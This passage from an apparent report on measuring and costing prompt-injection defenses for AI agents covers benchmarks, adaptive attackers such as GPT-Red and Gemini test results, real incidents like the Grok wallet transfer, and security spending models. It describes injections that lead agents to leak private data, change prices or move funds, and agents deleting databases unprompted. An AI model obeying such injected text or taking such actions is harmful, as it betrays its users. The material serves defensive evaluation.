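Running each attack both with and without the defense reduces the number of attacks a team needs. If the defense blocks half of the successful attacks and never causes a new one to succeed, about 390 attacks are enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 4% to 2%. If 3% of attacks stop working and another 1% start, the team needs about 780. The team needs more attacks when outcomes within a scenario are correlated. With ten attacks per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,140 attacks per group needed without pairing would be multiplied by 5.5, to more than 6,000.

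A team that can't run thousands of trials can use stronger attacks, so that the success rate without the defense is closer to 30% than 4%. The team will get a clear answer with far fewer trials, but that answer will apply to the stronger attacker.

### What each testing tool can establish

Teams usually start with AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of task and attack, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The agent works in a simulated bank, office or travel site, and the software checks what its tool calls changed, so no model has to judge the result. This makes AgentDojo useful for measuring how many ordinary tasks a defense spoils and whether it stops well-known attacks. Its attacks are fixed, so a tester has to add an attacker such as AutoDojo to learn how the defense handles attacks that adapt to it.

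PIArena, Geng and colleagues' platform, lets a tester combine any of its defenses with any of its attacks and sets of tasks, which makes like-for-like comparisons easy. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, such as question answering and summarising. The "known tricks" attack is a fixed template, and the adaptive attack rewrites its text in response to the defense.

| Defense | Clean utility | Attack success, known tricks | Attack success, adaptive |
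|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer (cleans the text) | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ (trained model) | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter (cleans the text) | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 72% | 22% | 79% |

On the fixed attack, PISanitizer looks like the best choice because it has the lowest attack success rate and doesn't reduce utility. Under the adaptive attack, it does worse than the other three. A static test can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong product and to overrate it. However, part of the rise in attack success rate comes from the number of attempts, because the adaptive attack tries many candidates per case and is scored as successful if any of them works.

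PIArena can also test attacks that an action log would miss. In one experiment, the injected text contained false information about the user's question but no instructions. It misled the model in 81% of cases, both without a defense and with PIGuard. Most of PIArena's own tasks involve a single answer rather than a long series of actions, so an agent's owner would still need an agent benchmark.

The strongest automated attackers belong to AI companies. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a range of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts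 by GPT-Red or the human testers, so the gap may reflect effort as well as skill.

This result seems to conflict with the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, in which people together broke more cases than an automated search did. The attackers differed, though, and a crowd of several hundred has an advantage over any one tester. Automated attackers have clearly improved, but it is too early to drop human testers, who bring ideas from outside the model's training.

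GPT-Red also worked on a live system, an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the tool calls. Its attacks then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This result is more convincing than most laboratory scores because the test included the real agent's own setup.

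OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other teams can't run it on their own defenses and have to rely on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections works on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had used GPT-Red to train that model. This result is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods.

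An outside team can instead use a general model or a coding assistant as the tester. The assistant can read the defense's code, write attacks, run them on an isolated copy of the agent and revise them. AutoDojo works roughly this way, using an ordinary commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the injections inside a fixed loop. If the tester breaks the defense, the team has a counterexample with little effort. If the tester fails, the result is less conclusive. OpenAI compared GPT-Red, a specialized attacker, with GPT-5.5, which it had only prompted to attack, on ten scenarios of data theft from a coding agent. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. Ten scenarios are few, but the result suggests that a defense can withstand a general assistant and still fail against a specialized attacker.

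Public contests are a source of varied attacks. In LLMail-Inject, participants tried to get an email assistant to make tool calls that its user hadn't authorised. The organisers varied the model, the defenses and the way the assistant retrieved messages. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks, far more than one company's testers would produce.

A contest can show that a defense can be broken, or that it withstood a known amount of effort. The share of entries that succeed isn't a realistic attack success rate, because participants send many variants of the same idea and spend their time on whichever defenses interest them. The attacks from LLMail-Inject are public, so other teams can reuse them, but once a defense's developers have trained on them, they become another static test.

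### Repeated testing of Gemini

Google has carried out much of this protocol on a commercial product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes attacks the company has run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In each scenario, a user asks the model to summarise an email or calendar event. The attacker has put text in that item to make the model send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

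The attacker doesn't know the private detail or the conversation. To keep the attack from depending on one conversation, the researchers wrote 2,000 artificial ones for each scenario and split them into separate sets for developing, checking and finally testing the attack. An attempt counts as a success only if the model calls the function with the private detail in it, rather than just printing the text of such a call.

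Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections found in this way. When the researchers reran attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran three automated attacks that adapted to the new model. TAP uses only the model's output, while the other two also use its probabilities.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
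| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the 18%. That figure came from other tools and a wider range of private data, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but their warning still applies. The success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six rows, but an attacker would use the best of the three methods, and with that method the rate in the calendar scenario fell by only about five points.

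The calendar tool was also the one Google had kept out of the training data. Against TAP, the training helped much more with email, which was in that data. One tool of each kind is too few to show how well the protection transfers, especially since the Beam Search attack failed completely on the calendar. Still, testing only email would have missed the worst result.

In an earlier round, the researchers tried eight added defenses on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defense did at least as well as attacks developed on the undefended model. In the other eight, they did worse. The researchers suspect that a defense can give misleading feedback to the search for an attack without making the model any safer. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

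Shi and colleagues tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, and the attacker needed only one extra function call, so the results could overstate the danger to an ordinary user. They could also understate the danger from a new method, because the attacks on Gemini 2.5 used the same three methods that had supplied its training examples. Whatever the exact rates, a team that upgrades its model has reason to repeat such tests, because last year's result may no longer apply. As Gemini became more capable, it didn't become similarly resistant to injection, and versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

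### Evidence from deployment

A laboratory test shows how a defense performs if the specified attacker targets the assistant. A team can learn whether the defense works in its actual setting and reduces incidents only from the assistant's real use.

The safest way to begin is to run the defense silently, logging what it would have blocked without blocking it. The team can use the log to measure false alarms, and it might also reveal a real attack, but it won't include attacks that the defense misses. A silent trial also doesn't show what the agent does after a block, such as trying the same action through another tool. The trial should be short because users remain unprotected while it runs.

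Planted tests can help a team estimate how many attacks a defense misses. The team sends injections with a harmless goal, such as moving a dummy file, to accounts it controls or to those of colleagues who have agreed. Because it knows how many it sent, it can calculate the miss rate for these tests on the live system. Planted tests are especially good at finding installation mistakes, such as a filter that reads email bodies but not attachments, or one that an update has switched off. They are usually copies of known attacks, though, so a good result is weak evidence that the defense will stop new ones.

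A staged rollout gives the defense to some users before others, so the team can compare the two groups on completed tasks, complaints, planted tests and incidents. The team should choose the first group at random, since volunteers may be more careful than other users. It should also compare the groups over the same weeks. If it compared this month with last month, it could mistake the end of an attack campaign for the effect of the defense.

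Attackers who choose the easiest route, as Herley describes, may concentrate on unprotected accounts if they notice that the others are harder to rob. The protected group will then look safer partly because attacks have shifted to the other group, and some of the difference will disappear once everybody has the defense.

Incident counts are the most direct evidence and usually the scarcest. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a defense halves the incident rate, a team comparing equal groups with and without it needs about 70 incidents in total. If one unprotected user in a thousand suffers an incident each year, collecting that many takes more than 90,000 user-years. Herley gives the example of an attack that reaches one user in a million each year, for which a comparison would probably require following millions of people for several years. A single company with a few hundred assistants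 will almost never be able to prove this way that a defense works, and a year without incidents is weak evidence too.

Incident counts can also mislead because they leave out attacks that nobody notices. Suppose a company suffers 40 successful injections a year and notices 10% of them, so it records four. It then installs a filter that halves the number to 20 and also alerts staff to suspicious activity, so they notice half. The company now records ten incidents, and the defense appears to have more than doubled the problem. If a defense instead makes staff less watchful, recorded incidents can fall even when successful attacks don't.

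The team can look for incidents in the same way in the groups with and without the defense, for example by having someone read a random sample of sessions without knowing which had it. The team can also plant injections to estimate how many successful attacks go unnoticed. If staff reports and logs reveal 12 of 40 planted injections that succeed, the detection rate is about 30%, so six recorded incidents suggest about 20 real ones. The true number may be higher because real attackers, unlike the team's testers, have a reason to hide.

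## How can benefits and costs be weighed against each other?

From tests and incident records, a team can estimate how many attacks its filter stops and how many harmless emails it flags. To judge whether the filter is worth having, the team needs both in the same unit, usually dollars per year:

net benefit = losses avoided − false alarm costs − running costs − losses from wider exposure

The last term covers the harm an owner invites by giving the agent more permissions because she trusts the defense.

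Suppose one kind of attacker makes n attacks a year, which succeed with probability p without the defense and q with it, and each success costs L. The defense prevents yearly losses of n(p − q)L. If new permissions raise the cost of a success by ΔL, they add nqΔL to yearly losses, because only attacks that get past the defense do the extra damage. The yearly cost of false alarms is the number of harmless items, times the false alarm rate, times the cost of handling one alarm.

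### Opportunistic and targeted attackers

The team should estimate losses separately for opportunistic and targeted attackers. Opportunistic attackers send the same attack to many targets. Targeted attackers pick a victim worth the effort, study the defense and keep adapting their attack. Opportunistic attacks are much more common, but they usually fail and usually do less damage when they succeed.

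For opportunists, the team can take p and q from static tests. For targeted attackers, it can count a whole campaign as one attack and use an adaptive attacker's success rate within k attempts.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives the email assistant to its staff and is considering a filter. All the figures are invented.

| | Opportunistic | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 500 | 2 campaigns |
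| Success rate without the filter | 5% | 80% |
| Success rate with the filter | 1% | 70% |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without the filter | $50,000 | $320,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the filter | $10,000 | $280,000 |

The filter avoids $40,000 of each kind of loss, or $80,000 in total. The assistants also read one million harmless items a year. The filter wrongly flags 0.4% of them, and each false alarm costs $5, so false alarms cost $20,000. Running the filter costs another $15,000, so the company gains $45,000 a year.

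The filter reduces the expected number of successful attacks from 26.6 a year to 6.4, or by about three quarters. It reduces the expected loss only from $370,000 to $290,000, or by about a fifth, because targeted attackers cause nearly all the losses and the filter hardly stops them. A company that counted only incidents would therefore overestimate the filter's benefit.

A small rise in the false alarm rate would also erase the gain. The filter breaks even at a rate of 1.3%. At 2%, false alarms cost $100,000 and the company loses $35,000 a year by using the filter. Attacks are so rare in this traffic that most alarms are false at either rate, which makes the cost of each false alarm as important as the number of them. The estimate of $5 might cover a few minutes of someone's time, but it would be too low if a false alarm lost the company an order.

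Now suppose the false alarm rate stays at 0.4%, but managers trust the filter enough to let the assistant make larger payments. This raises the loss from a successful targeted campaign by a quarter, to $250,000. The expected extra loss is 2 × 70% × $50,000 = $70,000, which turns the $45,000 gain into a $25,000 loss. A rise of about 16% in the loss per campaign would have canceled the gain. Larger payments presumably save the staff some work, but that saving would have to be worth more than $70,000 a year to justify the new permission.

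### How often attackers try

The 500 attacks and two campaigns are the hardest inputs to estimate. The best public evidence on opportunistic attacks comes from searches of the web. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Google's researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections they found were pranks, business promotion, notes meant to improve AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI systems off a site. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

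Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the one from November 2025. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media and private email.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Adding two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. These would be a nuisance to an agent's user but wouldn't steal from her.

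They also tested how often 13 models followed such text when summarising a page. The rate reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The example's 5% is therefore towards the high end for simple attacks. If the attacks' success rate were 1% and the filter cut it to 0.2%, the filter would avoid only $8,000 of opportunistic losses, and the company's total gain would shrink from $45,000 to $13,000.

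Attacks are far more common where the people who write the text have something to gain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 real resumes and found hidden injections in roughly 1%, a rate that has risen noticeably over the past year or two. That is over a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, though some of the difference may come from the detection methods. More than 90% of the injections in resumes contained no explicit instruction, so searching for familiar phrases, as both web studies did, would probably miss most of them.

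The example's rate of 500 attacks per million items is between these two rates. A company whose agents read news sites would probably see far fewer attacks, while one that screens job applicants could see many more. However, a padded resume will rarely cost the company $2,000.

Legitimate businesses are among the attackers. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts in emailed links, all written to make an AI assistant remember a company as a trusted source. They came from 31 real companies in industries including finance and health. If such a prompt works, the assistant may later give biased advice. The resulting loss is hard to estimate because the user may never learn that a better product existed. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not how often people clicked the links or whether the prompts worked, so its figures can't be used to estimate n or p.

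Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on criminal forums that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits from alarm about email attacks, but it reports that it hasn't seen criminals use such methods regularly or at scale. It suspects that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. But Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler has already found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

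None of these sources counts targeted campaigns. A search of public pages wouldn't find an email written for one company's assistant, because the sender has no reason to publish it. A company could start from how many times a year criminals target its staff for fraud, since the same criminals might attack its agents next. The resulting estimate is still a guess, and a company with few valuable accounts might reasonably put it well below two.

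### What incidents have cost

Records suggest that prompt injection has so far caused only a small part of the actual harm done by agents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and identified 72 in which an agent's own action did real harm outside a test. Only 2 of these were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In a typical case, an agent deleted the wrong database while doing what its user had asked. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections.

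The records probably undercount prompt injections, which are easier to miss than a deleted database. Even so, demonstrations outnumber recorded cases of harm by so much that a company shouldn't use the number of published vulnerabilities to estimate how many attacks it will face each year.

The loss figures are even less reliable than the counts. In May 2026 somebody used a prompt injection to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, tell a trading agent called Bankrbot to transfer three billion cryptocurrency tokens. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values them at about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value near $174,000 in its text. These estimates differ even though this is about as easy to value as a loss can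 be, since the number of tokens is public and they had a market price. For a leaked client list, a company would have to guess at legal fees, staff time and lost customers.

A past loss may also be a poor guide to the next one. When Wang and colleagues recreated the Grok incident offline, none of the five recent models they tested repeated the mistake, though a much older one did. The agent's permissions also mattered. According to BeInCrypto, the wallet had received a membership token that enabled the trading agent's full transfer powers. Without them, a successful injection would presumably have cost much less.

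*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events, but its data on financial losses were too patchy to analyse. The researchers warn that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. It also counts each event once, whether it had one victim or thousands. The researchers' employer sells security for agents, so they had a commercial reason to claim more than they did.

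A company therefore has to estimate most losses from its own circumstances. It can list what a successful attacker could access or do through the assistant, including the largest payment the assistant can make, and ask finance and legal staff what each loss would cost to put right. These estimates will be rough, but they will reflect the permissions of the company's own assistant rather than those of a cryptocurrency wallet.

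### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard model for how much to spend on security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the chance of a breach with no spending, L the loss from a breach, and S(z, v) the chance that remains after spending z. The expected net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar would avoid only one dollar of expected loss. They showed that, for two broad families of curves S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss with no spending. In the worked example, this limit is 1/e of $370,000, or about $136,000 a year.

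They also found that a firm may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable information if it is so hard to protect that the money would achieve more elsewhere. That could apply to targeted prompt injection. If spending another $50,000 on filters cut the success rate of campaigns only from 70% to 68%, it would save $8,000 a year in losses from targeted attacks.

Critics have mainly attacked the 37% limit. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether it held for every curve that met their assumptions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed such a curve for which the best amount was about 50%, and showed that slightly looser assumptions could push it close to 100%. Kjell Hausken showed in the same year that the limit can fail if early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more, as when a system is useless until it is finished. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds for a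 wide class of curves, those whose logarithm is convex.

For a team choosing a defense, not knowing the curve is a bigger problem than the exact limit. The company in the example has two points on it: an expected loss of $370,000 with no spending, and $290,000 after it spends $35,000 on the filter and its false alarms. Both of these curves pass through them:

- remaining loss = 370,000 / (1 + az), with a ≈ 0.0000079
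- remaining loss = 370,000 × e^(−kz), with k ≈ 0.0000070

The company should spend about $90,000 a year with one and about $136,000 with the other. If no better filter exists, further spending achieves nothing, so the company should stay at $35,000. We can't tell from the data which is right.

The model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas attackers may adapt to a defense or go elsewhere. Its most useful lesson is probably its rule for when to stop spending. A company should approve a more expensive filter only if the extra money avoids at least as much extra loss, not just because the whole system would still show a gain.

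### Where expected value misleads

Expected value spreads a rare large loss evenly over the years. In the example, the filter stops an average of one fifth of a targeted theft per year, which counts as a yearly saving of $40,000. But the company would save $200,000 about once in five years and nothing from targeted attacks in the other years. A large company can wait for these savings to average out, but a small one may not survive that long. If the two campaigns are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 96% without the filter and 91% with it. For a firm that a $200,000 theft would close, the filter therefore barely reduces the risk of closing, despite its expected gain of $45,000 a year.

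The difficulty is worse for rarer disasters. Suppose two measures cost the same. One removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $20 million loss, and the other prevents $25,000 a year in small thefts. The expected yearly savings are $20,000 and $25,000, which favours stopping the thefts. But the owner of a firm worth $2 million might sensibly choose the first measure, or buy insurance if an insurer will cover the risk.

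Irreversible harm gives a team a reason to wait that a single calculation can miss. Suppose that letting the assistant share client files would be worth $10,000 a month. There is a 10% chance that the defense has a serious flaw, in which case a leak costing $300,000 will occur in the first month and the company will withdraw the permission. Over a year, granting it now is worth

0.9 × $120,000 + 0.1 × ($10,000 − $300,000) = $79,000

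That looks like a good decision. But if a month of testing would reveal the flaw, waiting is worth 0.9 × $110,000 = $99,000, less the cost of the test. If the company could undo a leak at no cost, granting the permission now would be worth $109,000 and it would have no reason to wait. A leak of clients' tax records can't be undone, so a delay is often worth more for permissions that expose data than for those that change files with good backups.

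A company that counts only its own losses will also undervalue protection for other people. Suppose each opportunistic success costs the company $2,000 and its customers another $3,000. The filter prevents 20 such successes a year, which saves the customers $60,000. At the 2% false alarm rate, the company loses $35,000 by running the filter, but it and its customers together gain $25,000. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include such outside losses and found that firms that ignore them spend too little. The firm worth $2 million has a more extreme version of this problem, because it can't pay more than $2 million of a $20 million loss and others will bear the rest.

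Defenses can also burden outsiders. If a filter wrongly flags an honest applicant's resume, the employer may lose a few dollars of staff time, but the applicant loses a chance at a job, which isn't included in the $5 cost of an alarm.

Finally, a precise total can hide how much of it the team guessed. Instead of arguing over one best estimate, the team can ask what would have to be true for the filter to pay for itself. Each opportunistic attack adds $80 to the benefit (4% of $2,000) and each targeted campaign adds $20,000 (10% of $200,000). If there are a opportunistic attacks and c campaigns a year, the filter pays for itself when

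80a + 20,000c > 35,000

With no targeted campaigns, the filter covers its cost only if the company faces at least 438 opportunistic attacks a year, but two campaigns a year are enough to cover it without any opportunistic attacks. Because one campaign adds as much to the filter's benefit as 250 opportunistic attacks, the team should put most of its effort into checking the targeted figures, especially the fall from 80% to 70%. If that fall isn't real and the company faces only 100 opportunistic attacks a year, using the filter loses it $27,000 a year.

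### Removing a permission or isolating the agent

The filter's $45,000 gain is relative to an assistant with no defense. The company should also compare the filter with other ways of spending the money. Suppose it could instead remove the assistant's payment tool. Targeted campaigns would succeed as often as before, but the loss from each successful one would fall from $200,000 to $30,000. Staff would have to make 20,000 payments a year themselves, at a cost of $6 each.

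Or the company could keep the part of the assistant that reads strangers' mail isolated from private files and tools that send messages or make payments. Suppose this cuts the success rate to 0.5% for opportunistic attacks and 20% for targeted ones. Building and maintaining the isolation costs $90,000 a year, and the tasks the assistant can no longer finish cost another $100,000.

| Option | Losses avoided | Costs | Net gain |
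|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $80,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| Remove payments | $272,000 | $120,000 | $152,000 |
| Isolate | $285,000 | $190,000 | $95,000 |
| Remove payments and add the filter | $318,000 | $155,000 | $163,000 |

Isolation avoids slightly more loss than removing payments, but it costs so much more that it ranks second among the three single measures. Once payments are removed, the filter adds only $11,000 to the net gain instead of $45,000, because a targeted attack would then cost only $30,000. A company that bought the filter and later removed payments should therefore check whether the filter is still worth keeping.

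The ranking depends heavily on the number of targeted campaigns. With one campaign a year instead of two, removing the payment tool gains $16,000 and the filter gains $25,000. With none, removing the tool loses $120,000, while the filter still gains $5,000. The ranking also depends on how much the tool is worth. If each manual payment cost $12 instead of $6, removing the tool would gain only $32,000 even with two campaigns, and the filter would be the better single measure.

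Some evidence suggests that isolation stops more attacks than filtering does. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested AI resume screeners on synthetic resumes with hidden instructions. Channel separation alone, which keeps the resume's text apart from the screener's instructions, stopped every measured attack. The full set of filters without it let 16.7% of attacks succeed. However, the benchmark's adaptive attacks were paraphrases meant to get around the filter, so they may not have tested the separation as hard.

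Removing a permission can also prevent harm that agents do when nobody is attacking them, as in incidents collected by Wang and colleagues. A calculation limited to attacks leaves out this benefit. A filter that looks for injected instructions can't prevent such harm, because there are none to find. In simulations of reported incidents without an attacker, the five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs. Tracking where data came from, or asking the user to confirm an action, prevented all the harm in the incidents where the researchers tried those measures. But their simulated user approved only what the task required, while real users approve nearly everything.

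Suppose the assistant makes three mistaken payments a year, costing an average of $15,000 each. The filter stops none of them. Removing the payment tool avoids the full $45,000, minus any losses from the staff's own mistakes. With one targeted campaign a year, this raises the gain from removing the tool from $16,000 to as much as $61,000, compared with $25,000 for the filter.
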